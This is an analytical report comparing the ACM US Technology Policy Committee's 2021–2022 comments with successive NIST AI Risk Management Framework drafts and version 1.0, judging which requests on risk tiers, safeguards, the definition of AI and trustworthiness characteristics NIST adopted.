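# The ACM US Technology Policy Committee's comments on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, 2021–2022

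## Who commented, on which texts, and when?

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a guidance document for organisations that design, build, buy or use artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 as NIST AI 100-1. NIST has no power to regulate, so following the framework is voluntary. In the eighteen months before publication, NIST invited public comment on a request for information, a concept paper and two drafts. The commenters included the US Technology Policy Committee (USTPC) of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, and a group of experts whom the committee recruited. They produced three filings between August 2021 and spring 2022. The filings and NIST's texts are public, so readers can compare NIST's wording before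 and after each request.

### What Congress asked for

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The provision, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, gave NIST's director two years from 1 January 2021 to work on a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI systems. NIST had to provide standards, practices and procedures for developing trustworthy systems, assessing them and reducing their risks. It also had to set common definitions for many properties, including explainability, safety, privacy and bias, provide case studies, and align with international standards where appropriate. It could not require particular technology products or services.

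That ban is narrow. It would not have stopped NIST from recommending, say, stricter tests for a diagnostic system than for a music recommender. NIST set a wider limit itself. In its request for information, which the Federal Register (2021) published on 29 July, NIST wrote that the framework should be "risk-based, outcome-focused, voluntary, and non-prescriptive", with a catalogue of outcomes and approaches instead of one-size-fits-all requirements. The most ambitious ACM request, that NIST rank systems in risk tiers and specify safeguards for each, therefore conflicts with NIST's design preference, but not with the statute, as long as the safeguards stay recommendations.

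NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has two parts. Part 1 explains whom the framework is for, how to think about AI risk, and which characteristics make a system trustworthy. Part 2 contains the core, which has four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, roles and culture around risk. In Map, organisations establish what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect. In Measure, they test and track the risks they have found, and in Manage, they decide which risks to act on and how. NIST divides each function into numbered outcomes such as MAP 1.1, which makes it fairly easy to look for a particular request. NIST is now revising version 1.0, after the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The January 2023 text is the one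 that matters for judging the ACM comments.

### The timeline

NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), a running chronology on the agency's website, records most of the steps below.

| Date | NIST | ACM and its experts |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2021 | Request for information, comments due 19 August | |
| 19 August 2021 | | USTPC's letter |
| 24 August 2021 | Deadline extended to 15 September | |
| 19–21 October 2021 | First workshop | |
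| 13 December 2021 | Concept paper, comments due 25 January 2022 | |
| Probably 27 January 2022 | | Seven experts' comments on the concept paper |
| 17 March 2022 | Initial draft, comments due 29 April | |
| 29–31 March 2022 | Second workshop | |
| Spring 2022 | | USTPC's comments on the initial draft |
| 18 August 2022 | Second draft, comments due 29 September | |
| 18–19 October 2022 | Third workshop | ACM's new statement of principles (18 October) |
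| 26 January 2023 | AI RMF 1.0 | |

USTPC sent its letter on the last day of the original comment period. Five days later, in the Federal Register's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), NIST extended the deadline to 15 September because stakeholders had asked for more time, and said that earlier commenters need not resubmit. The later deadlines come from NIST (2021) for the concept paper, a NIST news release for the initial draft, and FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* (2022) for the second draft. NIST released the final framework 25 days after Congress's two-year deadline.

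### Whose view each filing carries

ACM has more than 50,000 members in the United States and about 100,000 worldwide. USTPC, which speaks for ACM to the US government, had more than 130 members in August 2021 and more than 160 by the time it commented on the initial draft. According to ACM, volunteers do most of the committee's work in standing subcommittees.

*Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* is a short letter of 19 August 2021 from the ACM US Technology Policy Committee (USTPC) itself. The committee did not ask for any particular wording. It quoted a passage from NIST's request about ethical values and public trust, said it fully agreed with that framing, and urged NIST to consider ACM's Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct, revised in 2018. It also attached the Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability, which contains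 nearly all the specific content in the filing. ACM's US policy body approved that statement in January 2017, and its European counterpart approved it that May.

The comments on the concept paper have a different status. NIST had invited USTPC to find reviewers among its members, and *Comments on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework December 2021 Concept Paper* describes itself as the "joint work product" of seven people: Ricardo Baeza-Yates, Thomas Y. Chen, Nick Diakopoulos, Abigail Matthews, Jeanna Matthews, Emanuel Moss and Arnon Rosenthal. All but Moss, a postdoctoral fellow at Cornell Tech and the Data & Society Research Institute, give a USTPC role beside their names.

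This document should be taken as the work of its seven contributors, not as a committee position, because USTPC itself later described it as "personal comments" by expert members. The contributors also distinguish it in a footnote from the comments that "USTPC itself" had sent in August. It is easy to mistake for a committee position because USTPC's name opens the first paragraph, the contact at the end is ACM's policy director, and Jeanna Matthews's Clarkson University web page, *Building the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, lists it as "ACM US-TPC Comments".

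The date is less certain. Matthews's page gives 27 January 2022, two days after NIST's deadline, but USTPC's later footnote gives December 2021. January seems more likely because the page gives an exact day, and the footnote may repeat the month of the concept paper.

ACM US Technology Policy Committee (2022) returned to speaking in its own name with its comments on the initial draft. The principal authors were Jeanna Matthews, co-chair of its AI and Algorithms Subcommittee, the former USTPC chair Stuart Shapiro, and Baeza-Yates. They made four general recommendations:

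- that NIST rank risks in a hierarchy of tiers;
- that it set guidelines for placing a system in a tier and recommend specific safeguards to match;
- that it recognise that market forces may often fail to protect individuals and society, so that government action may be necessary;
- that it widen its definition of AI to cover automated decision-making systems in general, including those that follow hand-written rules.

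An appendix adds twenty comments on individual lines and table entries of the draft.

Much of this repeats the concept paper comments, unsurprisingly, since Matthews and Baeza-Yates worked on both. But the committee softened some of the language. The seven experts had written that market forces "will often be insufficient" and that government action "is needed". The committee changed these to "may often be insufficient" and "may be necessary". Where the two filings differ, only the committee's wording is USTPC's position.

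### From the 2017 principles to the requests

The 2017 statement contains seven principles. In their comments on the concept paper, Baeza-Yates and colleagues asked NIST for "increased requirements" on four of them, mainly for systems that put lives at risk or operate in regulated areas such as hiring and credit.

| Principle of 2017 | What it asks for | Matching request on the concept paper |
|---|---|---|
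| Awareness | Owners, builders and users should know about possible biases and the harm they can do | None |
| Access and redress | Regulators should encourage ways for adversely affected people to question decisions and seek redress | Processes for inquiry and, as appropriate, redress |
| Accountability | Institutions should answer for decisions their algorithms make, even ones they cannot explain in detail | None |
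| Explanation | Institutions should explain the procedure an algorithm follows and the specific decisions it makes | None |
| Data provenance | Builders should keep a description of how they collected the training data and explore its potential biases | Collecting and maintaining data provenance information |
| Auditability | Institutions should record models, algorithms, data and decisions so that auditors can examine them | Support for auditing decisions |
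| Validation and testing | Institutions should validate models rigorously, document the results and test for discriminatory harm | Well-defined processes for validation and testing |

The wording shows that one text derives from the other. Both call for auditing in "cases where harm is suspected" and redress for those "adversely affected by algorithmically informed decisions". The contributors did not explain why they left out the other three principles. One possible reason is that NIST had already named accountability and explainability in its request for information. USTPC kept all four requests in its 2022 comments and added two: independent verification and validation for systems in the highest tiers, and a process for deciding whether anyone should build the system at all.

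ACM issued another set of principles on 18 October 2022, while NIST was still working on the framework. *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) lists nine principles, with new headings for legitimacy and competency, security and privacy, maintainability, and environmental impact. It does not say that it replaces the 2017 statement, and ACM (2022) announced it simply as new. However, a Clarkson University announcement includes the line "We are building on our 2017 Statement", and the trade site Biometric Update called it an update in *ACM adds to its list of principles on responsible algorithmic systems*. The 2022 text is best treated as a successor in substance, without assuming that ACM withdrew the older one. This matters little for the comparison with NIST, because USTPC sent the 2017 version.

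### What NIST's lists of commenters show

NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) has about ninety entries, including two for the same committee, listed as "ACM US Technology Policy Committee" and "U.S. Technology Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery". The second entry could be a duplicate or a different document. It could also be a misplaced copy of the committee's comments on the concept paper, which open with a similar form of the name, but the name is the only evidence for this. The only USTPC comments on the initial draft whose content is established are those by Matthews, Shapiro and Baeza-Yates.

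NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* contains no ACM entry. USTPC's line comments therefore refer to page and line numbers in the March 2022 text, which NIST rewrote twice before publishing version 1.0.

### How to judge whether NIST adopted a request

If a phrase that USTPC requested in spring 2022 appears in NIST's August draft, it may have come from USTPC, but it may just as well have come from one of the dozens of other commenters, a workshop, or NIST staff reconsidering their own text.

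Other groups also saw their own influence in the second draft. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, told NIST that it was happy to see some of its earlier feedback there. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Call for Comments AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) applauded changes that reflected feedback on the initial draft. Participants at the March workshop also discussed at least one ACM topic. Wiley Connect's *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) lists the difficulty of defining "AI" and "risk" among the workshop's main points.

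Congress is another possible source. In the 2020 Act, it told NIST to define aspects of trustworthiness including validation and verification, authorised NIST to support work on auditing mechanisms, and ordered best practices for documenting where datasets come from. So three of the four requests that descend from the 2017 principles overlap with instructions or powers NIST already had when USTPC commented. Redress for affected people has no counterpart in that section of the law, so it is the more informative case.

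NIST's chronology lists no published replies to individual comments, which would help trace their influence. NIST did prepare a brief summary of the responses to its request for information before the October 2021 workshop, and it promised to incorporate feedback on the initial draft into the second. Both acknowledge the comments collectively, and neither connects a change to a commenter.

The texts can show only whether NIST's wording before a comment already contained what the commenter wanted, whether AI RMF 1.0 contains it, and in some cases whether others asked for it too. A request counts as adopted if its substance was missing from the NIST text under comment and is present in version 1.0. It counts as partly adopted if version 1.0 has only some of it, or has it in a clearly weaker or more general form. It is not adopted if version 1.0 lacks it, and already present if NIST had it before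 the comment arrived. These labels describe agreement between texts, so "adopted" doesn't mean that the comment caused the change. The case for a causal link is weaker when more people made the same request.

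## Did NIST adopt the proposed risk tiers and the safeguards tied to them?

NIST did not adopt the tiers. AI RMF 1.0 tells organisations to put the most effort into their worst risks and singles out serious injury and death, but it does not define classes of system with their own safeguards. Most of the proposed safeguards are in the final text in some form, partly because NIST already had several of them before the ACM asked for them.

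### What the commenters proposed

Baeza-Yates and colleagues, the seven experts who commented on the concept paper, proposed sorting systems into "system integrity levels" by the harm they could do. Organisations would have to do more to manage risk at the higher levels. Applications that put human life at risk would be at the top, followed by applications in regulated areas such as hiring, credit and housing. Reach would also count, so a system with a million customers would need more safeguards. The experts wanted "more prescriptive standards" for the top two levels, and they doubted that a voluntary framework could create enough trust in AI.

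In its comments on the initial draft, USTPC kept this ranking, added the allocation of public resources to the second tier, and compared the million-user system with one that had a thousand users. The experts had written of requirements, but the committee asked only for guidelines to help organisations find the right level for a system, and a recommended set of activities for each level. Its list had the four safeguards that come from the 2017 principles (verification and validation, audits, data provenance and redress) and the two newer ones (independent checks for the highest tiers and a decision on whether to build the system at all).

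Organisations that deploy a system could then argue for the tier they think it belongs in, and disclose which recommended conditions they had and had not met. The experts had suggested similar disclosure as a fallback if NIST could not feasibly require specific tasks.

NIST would have had to do a lot of work to turn this outline into a scheme. USTPC described two tiers and ended the list with "etc." The independent check was the only safeguard it tied to particular tiers, and it didn't explain whether a very large hiring system would move up to the top tier or stay in the second with more safeguards.

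### Why the commenters did not trust the market

One argument for government standards is that organisations must pay for safeguards while other people bear much of the risk. Organisations often buy or build automated decision-making systems to make their own decisions faster and cheaper, and protecting the people affected adds expense and delay. USTPC added that individuals can't really inspect some products for themselves, giving food and pharmaceuticals as examples. It concluded that government might have to set standards and possibly enforce them.

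The committee acknowledged that NIST has no regulatory authority, so it proposed published tiers with voluntary disclosure. These would help with the inspection problem, since a hospital choosing between two products could compare what each supplier had done. They would do less about incentives, because a rejected job applicant does not choose the employer's software, and the companies most willing to disclose are likely to be those with the least to hide.

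NIST had already conceded part of the point in the initial draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), where it warned that using the framework alone would not provide "the appropriate incentives" for effective risk management. It kept that warning in version 1.0. But NIST was writing about incentives inside organisations, and its remedy was commitment from senior leaders and a change of culture. It did not add the requested argument that markets may fail to protect the public, or that government may need to step in.

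### NIST's own "tiers" were something else

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) included Implementation Tiers, which are easy to confuse with the risk tiers the ACM proposed. The Implementation Tiers would help people discuss whether an organisation had sufficient processes and resources to manage its AI risks, including engineering tools and engineers with the right expertise. NIST modelled the structure on its cybersecurity and privacy frameworks.

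Implementation Tiers would therefore have classified organisations, while the ACM tiers classify systems. A two-person start-up selling software that doses insulin could have a lower Implementation Tier than a well-staffed bank running a harmless chatbot.

Baeza-Yates and colleagues told NIST that they were unsure what its Implementation Tiers were for and suggested case studies to explain them. NIST then left the tiers out of the initial draft, offering to restore them if stakeholders found them helpful, and Version 1.0 also omits them. This omission is not evidence that NIST rejected the ACM's tiers, which were a separate proposal.

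### The case for leaving it to organisations

NIST kept its aim of a non-prescriptive framework in version 1.0. Risk tiers could fit that aim, because they avoid giving every system the same requirements. The ACM proposal conflicted with it by having NIST, rather than each organisation, list the safeguards for each tier.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *C TEC RFI RMF Initial Draft* (2022), a letter of 4 May from the Chamber's Technology Engagement Center, strongly supported letting organisations define their own risk thresholds. It urged NIST to avoid policy judgments and keep the framework flexible enough for organisations to incorporate standards as they develop elsewhere. The Chamber did not object to treating some systems as high-risk. It referred to "high-risk AI as defined by the company" and asked NIST to define impact and scale. It disagreed with USTPC mostly about who should decide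 which systems are high-risk.

The Chamber's position has some merit, because the field in which a system is used is a crude guide to its danger. Software that removes duplicate job applications is a hiring system, but it hardly needs the same safeguards as one that rejects people. USTPC's plan partly allowed for this, since deployers would argue for their own tier. But if companies also define "high-risk", the decision returns to the people whose incentives the committee distrusted. Recommended tiers with room for reasoned exceptions would have addressed much of both concerns.

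### What version 1.0 has instead

Before USTPC commented, NIST already wanted organisations to prioritise risks by impact and likelihood. It had also written that thresholds could establish levels of risk, "e.g., low, medium, or high", based on broad categories of harm. This was the closest any draft came to a tier. NIST dropped it in the second draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (August 2022), and wrote instead that the risks an organisation considers highest call for the most urgent attention and the most thorough process.

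Section 1.2.3 of version 1.0, on prioritisation, keeps that rule and adds a rough ranking. Systems trained on large sets of sensitive data, or whose outputs affect people, may call for higher initial priority than systems that interact only with other computers and use non-sensitive data.

NIST comes closest to ACM's top tier in section 3.2, where it calls for "the most urgent prioritization and most thorough risk management process" for risks of serious injury or death. This sentence was not in the August draft, so NIST added it at least four months after ACM's comments. By then there had been another round of public comment, in which ACM does not appear. NIST also added to section 3.4 that developers and deployers should consider adjusting their transparency and accountability practices when life and liberty are at stake.

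For everything below that level, section 1.2.2 leaves the decision to organisations. They should follow existing laws and sector guidelines on how much risk to accept, and set a reasonable tolerance themselves where no guidelines exist. Under GOVERN 1.3, also new in version 1.0, they then use that tolerance to determine how much risk management they need. As the commenters wanted, the level of risk determines the level of effort, but each organisation devises its own scheme. GOVERN 6.2 reserves one safeguard, contingency plans for failures, for third-party data and systems "deemed to be high-risk", but doesn't define the term.

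NIST partly adopted the ranking. It did not adopt the specific safeguards for each tier, the disclosure by deployers, or the rule about numbers of users. However, its definition of risk includes the magnitude of the consequences, which an organisation could take to include the number of users. The nearest equivalent to the proposed disclosure is MANAGE 1.4, under which organisations document the remaining risks to buyers and end users.

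### A dosing tool and a hiring filter

Suppose a hospital uses software to recommend drug doses, and a company uses software to filter job applications.

Under USTPC's scheme, the dosing tool belongs in the top tier because a wrong dose can kill. NIST would have published a list of safeguards for such systems, including independent verification and validation, and encouraged the hospital to disclose which ones it had completed. If the hospital had relied on the vendor's own tests, outsiders could see from the disclosure that the independent check was missing. The hiring filter belongs in the second tier and would have its own list, which would be longer for a tool screening a million applicants than for one screening a thousand. The committee did not say whether the second tier counts among "the highest risk tiers", so it is unclear whether the filter would need an independent check.

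The result for the hospital is similar under NIST's version 1.0. Section 3.2 calls for the most thorough risk management process, and section 1.2.2 directs the hospital to existing medical rules. But the hospital can use its own staff for the check, as long as they did not build the tool.

The two schemes differ most on the hiring filter. Under GOVERN 1.1, the employer must understand hiring law. It should probably also give the filter some priority because the filter affects people. The rest is up to the employer. If two companies bought the same filter, one could pay for outside testing every year while the other had its own analysts review it, and both could accurately say that they follow the framework.

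### What happened to the safeguards

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it works for its intended use. NIST had already listed both as testing activities in the concept paper, before either group commented. The final text is much more detailed. The thirteen outcomes under MEASURE 2 include documenting test sets and metrics, testing in conditions similar to actual use, and demonstrating that the system is valid and reliable.

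NIST partly adopted USTPC's request for independent checking. The initial draft, in March, said that an independent third party, or experts who were not front-line developers, should "ideally" judge whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks. By August this had become MEASURE 1.3, which calls for regular assessments to involve internal experts from outside the front-line team "and/or independent assessors". NIST kept the measure in version 1.0 and described separating the people who build models from those who verify them as a best practice. These provisions go further than the March text, but MEASURE 1.3 is not tied to any risk tier, and an organisation can satisfy it using only its own staff.

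The experts also wanted NIST to consider ways to encourage and enable third parties to test deployed systems, especially for errors that hurt specific people or groups. NIST did not adopt this request. It lets organisations invite assessors, but version 1.0 does not give uninvited testers access or a reason to test.

NIST partly adopted the request on data provenance. The March draft covered the collection and selection of data, but not keeping a record of where training data came from. In August, NIST added that maintaining the provenance of training data "can assist with both transparency and accountability", and the sentence is now in section 3.4 of version 1.0. That sentence describes a benefit of provenance, but none of the framework's numbered outcomes includes maintaining it. The timing is consistent with USTPC's influence, but Congress had also told NIST to develop best practices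 for documenting datasets.

The experts had hoped for a standard process for documenting how representative a dataset is and why particular features of the data should predict the output. Under MAP 2.3, organisations document their considerations about data selection and representativeness, but NIST does not provide a standard way to do so.

NIST did not adopt the request about **audits where someone suspects harm**, and it removed two references to auditing as it revised the framework. In the March draft, the first category under Govern covered policies for the "auditing of AI systems", among other things. In August, NIST replaced that list with the mapping, measuring and managing of risks. Version 1.0 then changed "ongoing audits or monitoring" of deployed systems to "ongoing testing or monitoring". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked NIST to state that auditing does not necessarily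 mean external audit, and had pointed out that audits vary in quality because technical standards for them are still developing. NIST did not add such a statement, and nothing in the texts shows why it removed the word. Organisations still have to track and respond to incidents under MANAGE 4.3, which is useful once they know something went wrong but does not ensure that an auditor can reconstruct a disputed decision.

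Developers often reuse datasets and models made for other purposes, which spreads responsibility for the risks across several organisations. Baeza-Yates and colleagues asked NIST to address the validation of these acquired components explicitly, and to encourage metrics and metadata that would help buyers validate them. NIST's concept paper did not cover third-party components, but the initial draft, released about seven weeks after their filing, included a category on them.

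Version 1.0 addresses the subject in three functions: GOVERN 6 covers policies for third-party software and data, MAP 4 covers the risks of all components, and MANAGE 3 covers monitoring, including of pre-trained models. It does not clearly instruct organizations to validate a component before using it. NIST acknowledges that developers and deployers may use different risk metrics and that developers may not reveal theirs, but it offers no shared metadata to fix this. NIST partly adopted the request, which is among the closer matches in this group.

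### Risks that are hard to measure

NIST partly adopted the experts' point about harms too slow or too vague to show up in a test. The experts gave the example of a media recommender that polarises someone's beliefs over several years through effects that are each small. NIST's concept paper had described AI's effects as long-term, improbable, systemic and high-impact, which leaves out such a case. Version 1.0 says that risks can be long- or short-term and high- or low-impact, which can include the recommender's effects. It also warns that hidden risks may grow as systems evolve, but a recommender can do this damage without evolving, and NIST does not discuss small effects that accumulate.

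NIST did adopt the experts' request for guidance on risks that nobody can measure. In the March draft it added mechanisms for tracking risks that are difficult to assess, which became MEASURE 3.2. In August it added to MEASURE 1.1 that organisations should document the risks they will not measure, and in January 2023 it extended this to risks that they "cannot" measure. NIST also cautions in section 1.2.1 that a failure to measure a risk does not make the risk high or low. This is sensible advice, because people can easily mistake an empty cell in a risk register for a zero. NIST did not adopt a related request for guidance on negotiating between stakeholders who judge the same risk differently. It recognises that perspectives differ, but gives no procedure for settling the difference.

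USTPC wrote that there are two layers of uncertainty, one in the model and one in the methods used to manage its risks. The passage it cited in the initial draft (printed pages 5 and 6, or pages 8 and 9 of the PDF) covered only the uncertainties of models and systems. In section 5.2 of version 1.0, NIST acknowledges that complexity and limited visibility between the people involved "can introduce uncertainty into risk management practices". MEASURE 2.13 also has organisations evaluate how well their own testing metrics and processes work. This counts as adopted because version 1.0 covers the second layer.

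NIST kept its position on thresholds. In the initial draft, it wrote that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where people have not worked out how to set risk thresholds. The committee replied that structured thinking about risks can help even without defined thresholds. NIST kept the sentence in section 1.2.2 of version 1.0 but changed "thresholds" to "tolerances". The committee seems right. A hospital that hasn't decided what error rate it will accept can still find out who might be harmed, record the tool's knowledge limits, and plan how to switch it off, all of which NIST recommends elsewhere in the same document.

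### Legal weight since 2023

State laws have given the framework some of the legal force that NIST could not, though less than once seemed likely. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with NIST's framework or a comparable one. The state repealed the act before it took effect and replaced it on 14 May 2026 with SB 26-189, which requires compliance from 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*). The new law sets duties directly. Banks, for example, will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions about customers, show the data behind a refusal and let people correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The rules were still in draft in late October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a delay of at least twelve months after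 final publication (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). In Texas, a law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to the framework, or with another recognised framework. Because NIST never defined risk tiers, following its guidance can support this defence without any fixed set of safeguards for the most dangerous systems.

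## Did NIST change its definition of AI and its list of trustworthy characteristics?

NIST rewrote its definition of AI and its list of trustworthy characteristics between the initial draft of March 2022 and the second draft of August 2022, then adjusted both again for version 1.0. Under the new definition, a system no longer has to learn from data to count as AI. This was most of what USTPC wanted, although NIST did not grant the committee's request to name automated decision-making systems. NIST also dropped the three classes it had used to group the characteristics of trustworthy AI. This resolved several of USTPC's line comments, in some cases only because NIST had deleted the disputed text.

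### From "learn from data" to any machine-based system

The definition matters because a company whose software falls outside it can reasonably conclude that the rest of the framework does not apply.

The concept paper did not define AI. NIST wrote only that AI technologies extend "algorithmic methods and automation into new domains and roles", which could describe nearly any software. The initial draft had a much narrower definition, in a box on its second page, that limited AI to algorithms that "learn from data in an automated or semi-automated manner".

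USTPC asked NIST to expand its definition of AI to cover automated decision-making (ADM) systems more broadly. It argued that the risks are similar whether a system learns from data or follows encoded rules, especially if the system is a closed box. This is convincing for the people affected, since a rejected applicant can't see where the rule came from and faces the same outcome either way. It is less convincing for developers, because an engineer can read and correct a written rule, which is rarely possible with the parameters of a large trained model.

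In the second draft, NIST replaced the definition entirely. It now described an AI system as an "engineered or machine-based system" that pursues "human-defined objectives", operates with varying levels of autonomy, and produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. NIST adapted this wording from a 2019 recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a 2022 international standard, ISO/IEC 22989. In version 1.0, NIST kept the definition but cut "human-defined", so that "a given set of objectives" no longer has to be defined by humans.

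### Testing the wording on a tenant-screening program

Suppose a landlord uses a program that recommends accepting or rejecting applicants for a flat. Its developer wrote the rules by hand. The program recommends rejecting anyone who has had an eviction filing in the past seven years or who earns less than three times the rent.

Under the March definition, this program is not AI because it learned nothing. If the developer had instead run old payment records through a statistics package and copied the resulting cut-offs into the program, that might have counted as learning in a "semi-automated manner". One program could then count as AI while another with identical rules did not, even though both treated every applicant the same way. This is a good reason to accept USTPC's argument.

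The August definition covers both programs. They run on a machine, the landlord has set an objective (finding tenants who will pay), and the output is a recommendation that decides whether somebody gets a home. A program with little autonomy still qualifies because NIST set no minimum. The January 2023 wording also covers both. It drops "human-defined", which makes no difference here because a person chose the objective, but could matter for a system that takes its goals from another program.

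Read literally, the definition therefore covers the hand-written program. Its vendor might not realise this, because an appendix to version 1.0 contrasts AI with "traditional software", which would normally include hand-written rules. About half of the fourteen risks in that appendix come from training data, the training process or pre-trained models.

The technology consultancy Avanade (2022) missed the change, even though it annotated the whole second draft and sent its notes to NIST. One of its margin notes, a page after the new definition, assumes that an AI system is "by definition a system that has been trained using data". If a reader this careful can miss the change, a small software vendor probably will too.

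The new wording is also very broad. Taken literally, it covers a spreadsheet that recommends when to reorder printer paper. Nobody will run a risk management process for one, so readers have to rely on their own idea of AI, which for many means machine learning. A sentence naming ADM systems would have helped. NIST comes closest in the section on bias, which mentions "automated systems that help make decisions about our lives", a phrase already in the March draft.

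NIST therefore partly adopted the request, though it may have had other reasons for the change. Congress had told NIST to align with international standards where appropriate, and participants at the March workshop had discussed how hard it is to define AI. NIST borrowed from the OECD and ISO and did not use the committee's own term, which fits these explanations at least as well as it fits USTPC's influence.

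### AI and machine learning

In machine learning (ML), software derives its rules from data. USTPC complained that the initial draft used "AI" and "ML" interchangeably, and asked NIST to distinguish them consistently. It attached the comment to the heading "Resilience or ML Security", but the draft contained many other examples. NIST defined accuracy as a property of "the ML model" and proposed to examine it with "standard ML metrics", in a section meant to cover AI systems in general.

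The committee also credited NIST with noting early in the draft that AI is more than ML, but the draft doesn't quite say this. The closest it comes is the phrase "AI, especially machine learning (ML) models" on page 8, and the definition on page 2 had already made the two more or less equivalent. NIST's usage was therefore consistent with its definition, and the problem was the definition itself. Once NIST dropped the learning requirement from the definition, it could no longer write "ML" where it meant AI.

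NIST removed nearly all of these references in the second draft. Version 1.0 has only three left: machine learning experts, machine learning attacks, and "limitations in AI and ML processes", where NIST doesn't spell out the abbreviation. This request counts as adopted, although NIST met it by deleting one of the terms instead of explaining the difference. The underlying assumption remains in Section 3.1, which warns about systems that generalise poorly to data and settings "beyond their training", although the tenant-screening program was never trained.

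### The three classes and the seven characteristics

NIST's discussion paper *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (15 October 2021) introduced its three classes of characteristics, sorted mainly by how people could measure them. An automated process could measure technical attributes without much human input, so designers could write target values into a requirements document. Socio-technical attributes, which arise from the technology together with the people around it, needed human judgement. Guiding principles such as fairness depended so heavily on context that nobody could measure them consistently across fields.

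The initial draft kept this scheme. The table shows where each characteristic stood in March 2022 and where it ended up.

| Class in the initial draft | Reason for the class | Characteristic | Heading in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Developers control it directly and can measure it by standard criteria | Accuracy, reliability, robustness | Valid and reliable |
| Technical | | Resilience or ML security | Secure and resilient |
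| Socio-technical | It depends on how people use and perceive the system | Explainability, interpretability | Explainable and interpretable |
| Socio-technical | | Privacy | Privacy-enhanced |
| Socio-technical | | Safety | Safe |
| Socio-technical | | Managing bias | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Guiding principle | It reflects the norms and values of a society | Fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
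| Guiding principle | | Accountability, transparency | Accountable and transparent |

NIST kept all twelve characteristics. In August it dropped the classes and grouped the characteristics under seven headings, only one of which, on fairness and bias, combines items from different classes. In January it added that "all characteristics are socio-technical system attributes". The list changed less than its new layout suggests, but NIST gave up the claim that some of these properties are purely technical and others purely a matter of values.

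The old scheme had an advantage over the flat list because it showed readers that checking accuracy is a different kind of job from judging fairness. Avanade raised this problem in its notes on the second draft, asking how anyone should measure whether a model "is explained" and compare the answer with a measurement of safety risk. NIST in effect answered in Version 1.0, which recommends human judgement in choosing the metrics and thresholds for every characteristic, including accuracy.

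### Comments on what belonged where

Three of USTPC's line comments concerned the borders between the classes.

NIST had described technical characteristics as factors "under the direct control of AI system designers and developers". USTPC replied that developers do not necessarily control every technical characteristic, and that some of the things they control are not technical. Both points are right. For example, the developer of a tenant-screening tool can't control how accurate it is in a city whose rental records are very different from the test data, but can decide what to tell landlords in the manual about the tool's limits, which is not a technical matter.

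NIST deleted the sentence along with the class. It also accepted part of the point elsewhere. In the introduction to the Map function in version 1.0, NIST writes that people responsible for one stage of a system's life often lack "full visibility or control" over the rest, which neither draft had said.

The committee also suggested that computational bias might be better treated as a technical characteristic. NIST briefly moved in that direction in its second draft, released in August, which included a separate outcome, MEASURE 2.6, under which organisations would regularly evaluate computational bias and document the results. In version 1.0 this became MEASURE 2.11, which covers fairness and bias in general. The change was sensible, since the August draft had no separate measurement outcome for other kinds of bias. But the final text gives computational bias no special technical status,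 and it no longer has a class of technical characteristics that could include it.

USTPC's third suggestion was that transparency looked socio-technical by NIST's own definition. NIST's initial draft had already given transparency as an example when introducing the socio-technical class, but three pages later it listed transparency as a guiding principle. The October 2021 taxonomy had the same inconsistency. Version 1.0 nominally adopts USTPC's suggestion by calling transparency socio-technical, but it also applies the label to accuracy and everything else on the list, so the label is no longer very informative.

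All three comments became moot when NIST removed the classes. Counting them as adopted would be misleading, because USTPC had proposed moving items between the classes, not abolishing the classes.

USTPC was not the only critic of the classes in touch with NIST. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), a letter of 28 September from a group of researchers, commended NIST for removing the "previous, confusing split" and for confirming that all the characteristics involve human judgement. The same group had also commented on the March text, in UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (2022), and on the two documents before it. Its later praise doesn't show who persuaded NIST to make the change.

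### Safety, explainability and bias

The remaining comments on individual characteristics were about substance, and NIST met them more directly.

In the initial draft, NIST wrote that people often consider safety "through a legal lens". The October taxonomy helps to explain this phrase. Its main example was medicine, where experts decide whether a drug is safe enough and a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration maintains the measures. USTPC objected that safety has a strong technical component, which NIST seemed to discount even though the methods it then listed were technical: simulation, testing, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut a system down. Avanade also disputed the legal framing, pointing out that safety programmes in manufacturing and utilities may have legal considerations but exist mainly to protect employees from injury and death.

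USTPC's comment counts as adopted. NIST dropped the phrase in August and took its definition of safety from a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723. It also added an outcome on safety testing, which became MEASURE 2.6 in version 1.0. This outcome calls for organisations to demonstrate that a system is safe and can fail safely, using metrics for reliability, robustness, monitoring and response times to failures.

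Wording in one draft did not always reach version 1.0. In another request about safety, Avanade had asked NIST to include mental health. The August definition covered "physical or psychological harm", but NIST cut those words from version 1.0, leaving a more general reference to danger to life and health.

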